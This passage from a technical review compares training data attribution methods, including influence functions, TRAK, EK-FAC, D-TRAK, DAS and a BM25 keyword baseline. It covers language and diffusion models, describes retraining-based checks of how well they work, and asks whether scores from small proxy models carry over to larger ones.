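Outside evidence supports one finding, that a training sequence had a substantial influence only if it presented the relevant phrases in the same order as the query. For example, text that names George Washington before mentioning the first president had little influence on a query that mentions the first president and then completes the name. Grosse and colleagues caution that this result concerns influence functions, and that actual training might still generalize across word orders. But in 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported the same failure in language models they had fine-tuned on new facts. Models trained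 on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", which they called the "reversal curse".

An influence score of 0.1 means adding one more copy of the sequence would raise the probability of the query's completion by about 11%. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and on the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The behaviour therefore seems to depend on a great many sequences, and a removal test would have to remove thousands of them to have a clear effect.

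### Keyword search as a baseline

BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search. In its simplest form, it adds up a weight for every word that the query and a document share. If $n$ of $C$ documents contain the word, the weight is

$$\log\left(\frac{C - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

In a million documents, a word that appears in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The full formula also adjusts for repeated words and document length.

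BM25 doesn't use the model, so its ranking is the same whether or not the model learned anything from a text. If an attribution method finds no more than BM25 does, the results don't show that computing gradients was worthwhile.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) introduced TrackStar, an attribution method designed for pretraining data. TrackStar compresses the gradients by random projection, corrects them with a matrix built from the compressed gradients, and scales each one to length 1 so that long gradients can't dominate. Sindlinger and colleagues report that it did worse than BM25 at finding training text that states the fact in the query. They also cite a 2025 study in which Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in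 only 30% to 55% of cases.

These results may occur because the scores are poor or because the model learned the fact largely from text that doesn't state it. Retrieval alone can't show which explanation is right. Dai and colleagues similarly note that when a highly ranked text doesn't contain the fact, it is unclear whether the text is meaningful or only noise from a poor method.

### The tail-patch test

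The tail-patch test, which also comes from the TrackStar paper, looks for an effect on the model instead. A researcher takes the $k$ highest-ranked training examples, trains the finished model on them for one more step, and measures how much the probability of the query changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used a version that ignores the direction of the change:

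$$\tau_k = \frac{|p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}|}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The experiments used two GPT-2-style models trained from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. The queries were sentences the models had generated. The table gives $\tau_k$ in per cent. GECKO compares texts by their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their content. DABGO, the paper's proposed method, trains one copy of the model towards the generated sentence and another away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

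| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| GECKO | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, one training step on the best example by keyword search more than doubles the probability of the average query, while TrackStar's examples do barely better than random ones. This test favors gradient similarity, which estimates the effect of one training step. A method designed to depart from gradient similarity will tend to score worse, even if it better predicts the effect of removing examples from the training data.

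Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the Gutenberg model without the 20, 50 or 100 training examples that each method ranked highest for each of four generated sentences. Removing DABGO's examples raised the loss more than removing those from BM25, TrackStar or GECKO. The test used only four sentences, and the training examples were overlapping windows of text, each sharing half its length with the next. Removing one window leaves all of its words in the neighbouring windows, which makes the test harder for every method.

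### Removing a grammatical property or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check their labels before testing influence scores. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences should explain the difference between the two models' answers to those queries. They then tested whether influence scores would identify those sentences.

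The models had the GPT-2 small or GPT-2 medium architecture, and their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed documents. One additional model was trained on Wikipedia. The grammar queries were minimal pairs, meaning two sentences that differ in one respect and of which only one is correct. To isolate that difference, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence in a sample of 5 million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

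The table shows precision at 10 (the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property) for the best of three influence methods. The grammar results come from the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
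| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% | Lower |

The influence figures for grammar all come from K-FAC, and those for facts come from TrackStar, with K-FAC close behind.

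BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns is an artefact of the test's design. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one keyword score from the other amounts to searching for "himself". The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. If the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction cancels "Paris", and any sentence about France ranks as high as one about Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, so its low rank here doesn't contradict the TrackStar result.

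The 86% for quantifiers after "there" is the highest figure for an influence method, but this property has the weakest support from retraining of the four grammatical properties. Models retrained without sentences containing words that need a negation fell from 86% to 54% accuracy on those words, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On quantifiers after "there", the larger retrained models stayed well above chance, either because the filter missed some sentences or because the property is easy to learn from other text. Few pairs can then have met the condition that only the full model gets them right, so the influence method's 86% presumably rests on a small number of queries.

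### Why facts are hard to trace

Low precision for facts may have more to do with how models learn facts than with influence functions. The Wikipedia corpus supported 3,221 of the benchmark's facts, meaning that both entities appeared together at least ten times. The full model knew 20.5% of these, or about 660. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of a known fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. The model trained on the remaining text lost only 261 of the known facts and still answered about 400 correctly.

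Even some of the 261 losses may not be due to the removed sentences. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts, so the new model must also have got roughly 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by the multiple-choice format. If the corpus no longer mentions Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance is another possible cause, since they trained one model per condition and the two models saw their data in different orders. If chance produced many of the gains, it probably produced some of the losses too, and no attribution method could trace those to the removed sentences.

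The sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for facts were usually related to the query. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these were among the 22% that had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a name in a very short text more weight.

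Similarly, many of the highly ranked sentences that lacked the grammatical property contained part of it. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" counts as an error in the test, although it could plausibly help because it also links the boy to a masculine pronoun.

### Removing the sentences that score highest

Dai and colleagues used retraining to test whether such near misses affect a language model with 67 million parameters. They computed EK-FAC scores for 15 grammatical phenomena and set aside all sentences that a hand-written filter recognized as direct examples. They then trained new models without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

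The query was a loss over several hundred minimal pairs. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its gradient is small for pairs the model gets right by a wide margin, so the scores depend mostly on pairs it gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. Dai and colleagues also divided each score by a measure of the training gradient's length.

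As a control, they removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. For every phenomenon and each of five initializations, removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest had a smaller effect. Accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when the removed sentences had scored highest for that phenomenon, compared with 0.3 points when they had scored highest for a different one.

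This is the best evidence so far that influence scores on pretraining data find text with a real effect. If sentences without the property can matter this much, the previous study's precision of 30% may understate how well the scores work. The two studies used different models, corpora and versions of the score, so nobody can say by how much.

For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, Dai and colleagues also tried removing 60,000 of those. Accuracy fell less than it did when they removed the high-scoring indirect sentences. But they chose the direct examples at random rather than by score, and many others stayed in the corpus, so the smaller drop doesn't show that direct examples matter less.

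The size of the drops is also hard to interpret. They were largest for phenomena the models had barely learned, including one that the original models got right only 31% of the time. The scoring and test pairs also came from the same templates, with a small vocabulary. Removing the high-scoring sentences may partly have shifted the model's preferences about these templates, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Because they removed all 60,000 sentences together, the result doesn't show that the first sentence on the list matters more than the 50,000th, or that the scores predict how large an effect will be.

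All the retraining evidence on pretraining data comes from small models. The largest, GPT-2 medium, has about 350 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the larger model that Ruis and colleagues scored. In Sindlinger and colleagues' study, retraining confirms the labels, not the scores. Only two groups, Dai and colleagues and Berdoz and colleagues, trained models without the text an attribution method had picked. Dai and colleagues suggest that their approach may work for larger models because training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways, but they expect the influential text itself to look different.

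### Repeated facts and confident tokens

A pretraining corpus may state the same fact in dozens of documents, alongside many similar statements about other things. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied both conditions with invented facts, in a fine-tuning experiment designed to imitate pretraining. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and checked attributions mainly against labels showing which documents state the fact.

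In one task, the model learns that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and sometimes added distractors, which have the same format as the query but are about another function. They measured each method's recall for the documents that state the queried fact.

As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well because each function had a unique name. Representation similarity had beaten every influence method in the fine-tuning tests by Li and colleagues, but it did badly here, where the queries had a different form from the documents that answered them.

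Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor $1 - p$ is 0.5 for a token the model predicts with probability 0.5, but only 0.01 for one it predicts with probability 0.99. Once the model has learned a fact well, the token that states it contributes almost nothing to the document's score, and most of the score comes from less predictable words elsewhere in the document. Repetition would make this worse, since a model that has seen a fact 50 times is likely to be more confident about it.

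They remove the factor by using the gradient of the log-odds, and they average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 documents per fact, plus distractors, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01 without either change. Recall rose to 0.30 with the ten tokens alone, to 0.35 with the log-odds alone, and to 1.00 with both.

Perfect recall on labels doesn't make the new score a better estimate of influence. The model was trained on the cross-entropy loss, so a score based on the log-odds isn't the derivative that the influence formula requires. The new score might still be better at predicting the effect of removing a document from training. A document may have a small gradient now precisely because the model has already learned from it, whereas a model trained without the document would not have learned from it.

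Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing benchmark, by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining, and measuring the drop in factual accuracy, averaged over eight seeds. At the largest removal size, using the log-odds increased TRAK's drop from 8% to 40%. Making both changes increased the drop from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, with most of the increase due to the log-odds. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, so its large benefit on the invented facts may depend on how concentrated the evidence is in a few tokens.

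## Checking diffusion models

Researchers can retrain a small image generator hundreds of times, so most checks on diffusion models compare influence scores with the results of retraining, either by computing the LDS or by retraining without the highest-scoring images. These checks depend on which property of a generated image the scores should explain, a choice that matters less for classifiers.

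To train a diffusion model, a developer mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and trains a network to predict the noise from the mixture

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where the noise level $t$ usually runs from 1 to 1,000 and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2$ of the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$, averaged over noise levels and random draws of $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats until a clean image remains.

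For a classifier, the probability of the correct class is an obvious quantity to attribute. The nearest equivalent here is the probability of generating the image, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Researchers have used several substitutes:

- The training loss on the generated image, averaged over all noise levels, is the easiest to compute.
- The loss at a single noise level relates to one step of the generation.
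- The evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability of the image, combines the same losses with different weights.
- The image itself can be compared before and after retraining, if both models start from the same noise.

Changing only the weights given to different noise levels can change whether a training image counts as helpful or harmful. Suppose removing an image lowers the loss by 0.01 at a low noise level and raises it by 0.02 at a high noise level. The plain average rises by 0.005, so the image counts as helpful. If the low level is given three times the weight of the high one, the weighted average falls by 0.0025, and the image counts as harmful.

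### Attributing a single denoising step

Georgiev and colleagues chose the loss at one step because the features of an image tend to form within a short part of the process. For one horse generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10, they stopped at various steps and sampled many possible final images from each. The share that showed a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. Once the image was almost certain to be a horse, even the training images with the most negative scores were horses. They suggest that these images made certain features less likely that were not yet determined, such as the horse's colour. A training image can therefore help at one step and hurt at another, and averaging over the steps would partly hide both effects.

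For both CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, researchers computed TRAK scores from up to 50 trained models and compared them with the outputs of 500 models retrained on random halves of the data. TRAK was the only method that predicted the retrained models' losses along the whole trajectory on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, comparing pixels was competitive, especially in the early steps.

### A wrong loss that predicts better

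Most users have one trained model rather than 50, so in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) concentrated on scores from a single model. They trained 35.7-million-parameter models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-2, which here has 5,000 images of cars and horses. They also trained a 118.8-million-parameter model on 5,000 photographs of faces from CelebA, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings from ArtBench, using LoRA to train 25.5 million parameters. ArtBench-2 has 5,000 paintings in two styles, and ArtBench-5 has 12,500 in five. For the LDS, they describe training three models on each of 64 random halves of the data, or 192 models per dataset.

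The natural way to apply TRAK is to use the gradient of the training loss for both the query and the training images, and to use the retrained models' loss on the query as the reference value. Zheng and colleagues replaced the loss in the gradients with $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, the squared length of the predicted noise, but kept the same reference value. There is no theoretical reason to do this, since the new quantity leaves out the actual noise and the model was never trained to make its predictions small. The LDS nevertheless rose on every dataset. On CIFAR-2, even the average of the predicted noise over all pixels worked better than the loss.

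They named the modified method D-TRAK. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presented a later method that scored even higher. The table gives the LDS for generated images, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels. CLIP similarity compares images by their embeddings in a model trained on images and captions.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
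| CLIP similarity (cosine) | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Gradient similarity (dot product) | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| TRAK | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) | 0.307 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.328 |

TRAK scores much higher than gradient similarity in every column, so correcting for the rest of the training set is as useful here as it was for classifiers. The scores don't get worse for larger models. ArtBench-2 and CIFAR-2 both have 5,000 training images, and every method in the table scores higher for the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ArtBench-2 than for the small model on CIFAR-2. However, the two also differ in their data and in how much of the network was trained. Dataset size seems to matter more than model size, since the same 35.7-million-parameter architecture scored lower on the larger CIFAR-10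 than on CIFAR-2.

Attribution is also less accurate for generated images than for real ones. On CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS was 0.236 for held-out photographs and 0.159 for generated images, while D-TRAK's was 0.337 and 0.257. Results on held-out images alone therefore overstate how well a method would explain a model's own output.

The DAS row may not be directly comparable with the others. Lin and colleagues give the same figures as Zheng and colleagues for the older methods, but say that the CIFAR-10 test used one retrained model per subset, whereas Zheng and colleagues say three. Either the two papers describe the same models differently or DAS was tested on a different set of models. Using one model per subset would lower the highest LDS that any method could reach, so the difference is unlikely to have favoured DAS.

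### Why would the wrong loss work?

The two losses have very similar gradients. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the parameters, then for each noise level and draw

$$\nabla\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon\|^2 = 2J^\top(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon), \qquad \nabla\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2 = 2J^\top\epsilon_\theta$$

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the second gradient better preserves the information in $J$. To investigate, they multiplied $J^\top$ by a blend, $\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1 - \eta)\,\epsilon$, which gives the true loss at $\eta = 0.5$ and D-TRAK at $\eta = 1$, up to constant factors. The true loss had the lowest LDS of the blends they tried. The LDS rose towards $\eta = 1$, but also towards $\eta = 0$, where only the actual noise is left.

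A small example suggests why both ends of the blend could work. If a pixel's actual noise is 1 and the model predicts 0.9 for one training image and 0.99 for another, the errors under the true loss are −0.1 and −0.01, so the first image's gradient counts ten times as much. At either end, the two gradients count almost equally. The true loss thus gives very little weight to images the model fits well, even if it fits them well because it trained on them.

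The same thing happens in classifiers and language models, where the factor $1 - p$ shrinks the gradients of confident predictions. Zheng and colleagues note the parallel. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK predicts a classifier's loss better with gradients of the log-odds than with gradients of the loss. The awkward lesson that the best gradient for predicting a quantity may not be the gradient of that quantity does carry over from classifiers to diffusion models.

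Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the gap as well. At the end of training, the gradients of the true loss nearly cancel across the dataset, and the gradient for a single image may be small compared with the randomness from the noise draws. The gradients of the squared prediction, $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, need not cancel. If sampling noise matters, averaging over more noise levels should help the true loss more, and it does. In one experiment with generated images on CIFAR-2, the LDS with 10, 100 and 1,000 noise levels was 0.051, 0.121 and 0.155 for the true loss, and 0.162, 0.226 and 0.239 for the squared prediction, so the ratio between them fell from 3.2 to 1.5. When Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels and the best checkpoint, TRAK caught up with D-TRAK on ArtBench-2, but a clear gap remained on CIFAR-2.

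### The Diffusion Attribution Score's explanation

Lin and colleagues argue that the loss is the wrong thing to measure. Two models can make equally large errors in different directions, so their losses match although they would draw different pictures. The paper's example is a model trained on cats and dogs. If someone removes the cats and retrains, the same starting noise may produce a dog, with little change in the loss. DAS therefore estimates how far the predicted noise itself would move if the developer removed training image $i$. In simplified form, the score is

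$$\left\| \frac{J_q \big(\sum_j J_j^\top J_j\big)^{-1} J_i^\top r_i}{1 - h_i} \right\|^2$$

where $J_q$ and $J_i$ are the derivatives for the query and the training image, $r_i$ is the prediction error on the training image, and $h_i$ is its leverage. The division by $1 - h_i$ is the correction that makes influence exact in linear regression.

They generated 60 images with a CIFAR-2 model, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained, and generated the images again from the same noise. The change in the images had a Pearson correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. This supports the argument, but the higher correlation for predicted noise is unsurprising because the sampler builds the image from those predictions. With 60 images, the 95% confidence intervals also overlap, at about 0 to 0.48 for loss and 0.26 to 0.66 for predicted noise.

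The argument explains why someone might prefer DAS, but it doesn't fully explain the D-TRAK result. The LDS test still uses the ordinary loss as its reference value, so a method that ignores the loss should have no advantage. Lin and colleagues answer that the change in loss equals the squared change in predicted noise if the retrained model predicts as well as possible. But then retraining on less data could never raise the loss on the query, whereas in practice it usually does. Their answer works better if the original model is optimal, because any change to it would then raise the loss. Their answer also doesn't cover the other end of the blend, where the predicted noise drops out of the multiplier and the LDS still improves.

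Squared changes also can't be summed across images to get the squared change from removing them together. If two training images each move a prediction by 1 in the same direction, removing both moves it by 2, and the squared change is 4. If they move it in opposite directions, the squared change is 0. The sum of their scores is 2 in both cases. DAS clearly predicts the loss of retrained models better than D-TRAK does, but its derivation doesn't show why the sum of its scores should predict that loss.

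### Better curvature, and a second puzzle

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that D-TRAK changes the curvature matrix along with the gradients. TRAK builds its matrix from products of loss gradients, as does DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues applied to Stable Diffusion. Those products contain the prediction errors, whereas the Gauss-Newton Hessian for a diffusion model is the average of $2J^\top J$, which contains neither the errors nor the actual noise.

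Suppose again that the actual noise is 1, and the model predicts 0.9 for one image and 0.7 for another. In a matrix of loss gradients, the second image counts nine times as much as the first, because its squared error is 0.09 and the first's is 0.01. In D-TRAK's matrix, the first counts about 1.7 times as much as the second, which is closer to the equal weight the Gauss-Newton Hessian gives them. D-TRAK may therefore do well partly because its substitution happens to correct a poor curvature matrix.

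Mlodozeniec and colleagues approximated the Gauss-Newton Hessian with EK-FAC, which they adapted to the convolution and attention layers of diffusion models. With the loss as the reference value, their scores had a higher LDS than TRAK and D-TRAK in every setting they tested, without any substitution in the gradients. This fits the pattern from small classifiers, where better curvature approximations usually gave better predictions of retraining. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because TRAK also compresses the gradients by random projection. The paper did not include DAS, and Lin and colleagues did not include EK-FAC in their LDS tables, so neither paper gives a direct LDS comparison of the two strongest methods.

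The new method is also easier to tune. With EK-FAC, almost any sufficiently small damping worked reasonably well, whereas TRAK and D-TRAK sometimes failed completely when the damping was too small. Finding a good value requires an LDS test with many retrained models, and anyone able to retrain that many has little need for influence scores.

For language models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by approximating each query gradient with a low-rank matrix. This worked poorly for diffusion models, probably because their gradients aren't close to low rank. Storing the gradients at lower precision worked much better.

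A better curvature matrix did not fully resolve the puzzle. For predicting changes in the ELBO, using the ordinary loss for the query gradient gave a higher LDS than using the ELBO itself, which is the natural choice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues traced this to individual noise levels. The gradient at a high noise level often predicted changes in the loss at a lower level well, and sometimes much better than the gradient at that lower level did. They changed only the query gradient in these tests, so the curvature matrix can't be the cause. They do not fully explain the effect.

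They also found that the scores get the direction of the change wrong too often. Influence functions predict that removing some groups of images will raise the loss on a generated image and removing others will lower it. In the retrained models, the loss mostly rose. This is probably because a generated image already has a low loss under the model that made it, so changing the model's parameters in almost any direction raises the loss. A linear formula can't represent this, because it predicts that if a change in one direction raises the loss, the opposite change lowers it. The LDS doesn't penalize predictions in the wrong direction as long as the groups are ranked correctly.

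### Removing the highest-scoring images

Tests that remove the top-ranked images come closer to answering what an artist or a developer would want to know. They can use the generated picture itself as the reference value, because two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar images from the same starting noise.

Georgiev and colleagues removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images that scored highest for a given step, retrained the model, and used the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300 of the generation. They sampled 5,000 endings with and without the retrained model and measured the distance between the two sets. On both CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, removing the images TRAK scored highest changed the endings more than removing the images most similar by CLIP or by pixels. On CIFAR-10, they also regenerated 60 images from the beginning, and removing the images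 TRAK scored highest again had a significant effect.

Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images ranked most influential for each of 60 generated images, then retrained the model. On CIFAR-2, the median distance between the images generated before and after retraining was 5.9 with TRAK's ranking and 9.0 with D-TRAK's. Lin and colleagues report 10.6 for DAS. On ArtBench-2, where the distance is between compressed encodings of the images, the figures were 168 for TRAK, 188 for D-TRAK and 204 for DAS. The methods come in the same order on the LDS, so D-TRAK's advantage is unlikely to be an artifact of that measure.

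However, 1,000 images are a fifth of each of these training sets, so the result provides little evidence about the influence of a small group of images, such as one artist's ten paintings. A large pixel distance can also result from a small change, such as a horse moving slightly to the left. Zheng and colleagues compared D-TRAK's choices with TRAK's and with random images, but not with the most similar images according to CLIP, so this test can't show that D-TRAK is better than a search for visually similar images.

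Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 2% or 10% of the training data and measured the change in loss instead of the change in the picture. On CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, removing the images chosen with EK-FAC had a larger effect than removing those chosen with the other methods. They conclude that influence functions can find important images but don't predict the size of the change accurately enough for uses such as copyright disputes.

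### Large text-to-image models

None of these four studies fully retrained a text-to-image model the size of Stable Diffusion. The ArtBench tests repeated only the LoRA fine-tuning, so they measure the influence of at most 12,500 paintings on a model that had already been trained on a vastly larger collection. The LDS of 0.33 on ArtBench-5 doesn't measure that collection's influence, although a generated woodblock print may depend more on it than on the fine-tuning data. Georgiev and colleagues did retrain a text-conditional model on MS COCO, but that dataset is also tiny compared with those used to train commercial generators.

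Testing with planted examples takes less computation. In 2023, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues proposed tuning a pretrained text-to-image model on chosen images, so that the researcher knows which images influenced its new outputs. As with planted text, this establishes only the influence of the added images, not how the original training images should rank.

Other evidence relies on whether the highest-ranked training images resemble the generated image or share its class. Kwon and colleagues used class labels for Stable Diffusion, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, use a similar measure for their main comparisons. Their method, CADT, tracks how a model's internal activations respond to one factor, such as shape or style, during denoising. In one experiment, they trained a small model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked it for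 red triangles. Triangles made up 92% of the ten highest-ranked training images for CADT, 37% for DAS, 34% for TRAK and 1% for D-TRAK. Choosing images at random would give about 33% if the three groups were equally large.

The shape test counts a red circle as an error for a red triangle, although the circle could well have influenced the triangle. D-TRAK's 1% therefore doesn't necessarily contradict its much better results in the retraining tests. TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS also score the image as a whole, whereas CADT receives the factor of interest as part of its input. The experiment shows that CADT can separate shape from colour, which is useful, but not that removing the images it ranks highest would change the output most. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the effect of removing an image from their comparison and the effect of removing it and retraining the model.

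Even with unlimited computing power, full retraining might reveal little about an ordinary picture from a very large model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that once the training set was large enough, the probability of a generated image, the loss and the ELBO all stayed almost constant whichever half of the data they removed. They cite a 2024 study by Kadkhodaie and colleagues in which models trained on two separate, sufficiently large sets of images produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Such pictures may not depend heavily on any small group of training images, whereas a memorized image can result from a few near-copies in the training data.

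## Using a small model's scores in place of a large model's

Researchers who can't afford to retrain a large model often use a small one instead. Two different claims can justify this. One is that an attribution method that is accurate on a small model will also be accurate on a large one. The other is that training data influences small and large models in the same way. Papers often don't distinguish between them, but either could be true without the other. The same documents might influence both models even though EK-FAC's approximation of the Hessian is less accurate for the large one. Or a method might be accurate on both models and correctly find that different documents influenced each one.

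The claim about data is easier to test because the test doesn't require influence scores. A researcher can train a large model and a small proxy model on several versions of the data and compare how the two models' losses change.

### Swapping whole data sources

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training distributions. Six came from existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and Markdown files, and four from automatic selection methods, including one that deliberately picked harmful text. They tested the models on two samples of general text (C4 and the Pile), two sets of questions (SQuAD and TriviaQA), and two passage-completion tests (LAMBADA and HellaSwag). For each test set, they correlated the proxy's ten losses, one for each training distribution, with those of the 760-million-parameter reference model.

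The smaller models also trained on less text, so a proxy with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than the reference model. Its losses still generally correlated highly with the reference model's. The smallest proxy, which used 370 times less compute, matched the reference model well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The paper is inconsistent about the first proxy, which an appendix lists as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.

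Some proxies did no better than guessing on HellaSwag, but their losses followed the reference model's. This is possible because loss can improve before accuracy does. When the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the loss falls by 0.41, but the model still answers wrongly if it gives another option a higher probability.

Khaddaj and colleagues also compared losses on individual test examples. The correlation was high for the great majority of HellaSwag examples but weaker on SQuAD. The researchers still changed the training data by whole distributions, so these results are not evidence about individual training examples.

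Each correlation is also computed from only ten points, so a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98. A single unusual source can produce most of the correlation. Suppose nine sources give unrelated losses in the two models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tenth raises the loss by 1 in both. The correlation is then about 0.9, although the proxy gives no information about the other nine.

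Small models can misrank even whole datasets, depending on how they are trained as well as on their size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small models trained at standard learning rates ranked data recipes poorly. Choosing recipes with these models could raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25. When the small models used learning rates below 0.0001, the rank correlation between small and large models exceeded 0.92 for all three architectures tested.

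### Scores from small image classifiers

Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from ResNet-18 image classifiers of different widths and measured each set's LDS with the widest network as the reference. On ImageNet, the LDS stayed between about 0.19 and 0.21, even when the scores came from a network that they describe as 1,000 times smaller than the reference (the parameter counts, 242,000 and 181 million, give a ratio of about 750). On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the scores came from networks more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest one.

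This result is useful in practice because the small network's scores take far less compute and predict the large network's outputs almost as well as the large network's own scores do. But an LDS of 0.21 is low. Its square is 0.04, so the predicted ranks account for about 4% of the variance in the actual ranks, although training noise makes some of the rest unpredictable. Two sets of predictions that have correlations of 0.21 and 0.19 with the same outputs can have any correlation with each other between −0.92 and 1, so the small drop in LDS doesn't show that the two networks rank the training images alike. For example, both sets of scores might identify images of the right class but order them differently within it.

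The most helpful and most harmful images in the paper's samples overlapped considerably across widths, so complete disagreement is unlikely. The conditions also favoured agreement, because the networks differed only in width and Khaddaj and colleagues used a parameterization called μP, which lets networks of different widths train well with the same settings. Small and large language models usually also differ in depth and in the amount of training text.

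A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 came closer to removing individual examples. For each of four test images, the researchers removed up to 10% of the training images, chosen at random, by TRAK score or by similarity to the test image. They also removed 25% to 75% of the training images in the test image's class. Across these removals, the outputs of a network with 0.7 million parameters and one with 45 million had a roughly linear relationship. However, removing most of a class has such a large effect that it could account for much of this pattern.

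Later papers have claimed more than these findings support. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) applies the compute ratios from the language experiments to the TRAK result, which came from image classifiers. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes influence estimates from small proxies as "highly correlated" with those from large models. The experiments measured the losses of language models trained on different sources and the LDS of image classifiers, not the correlation between two language models' influence scores.

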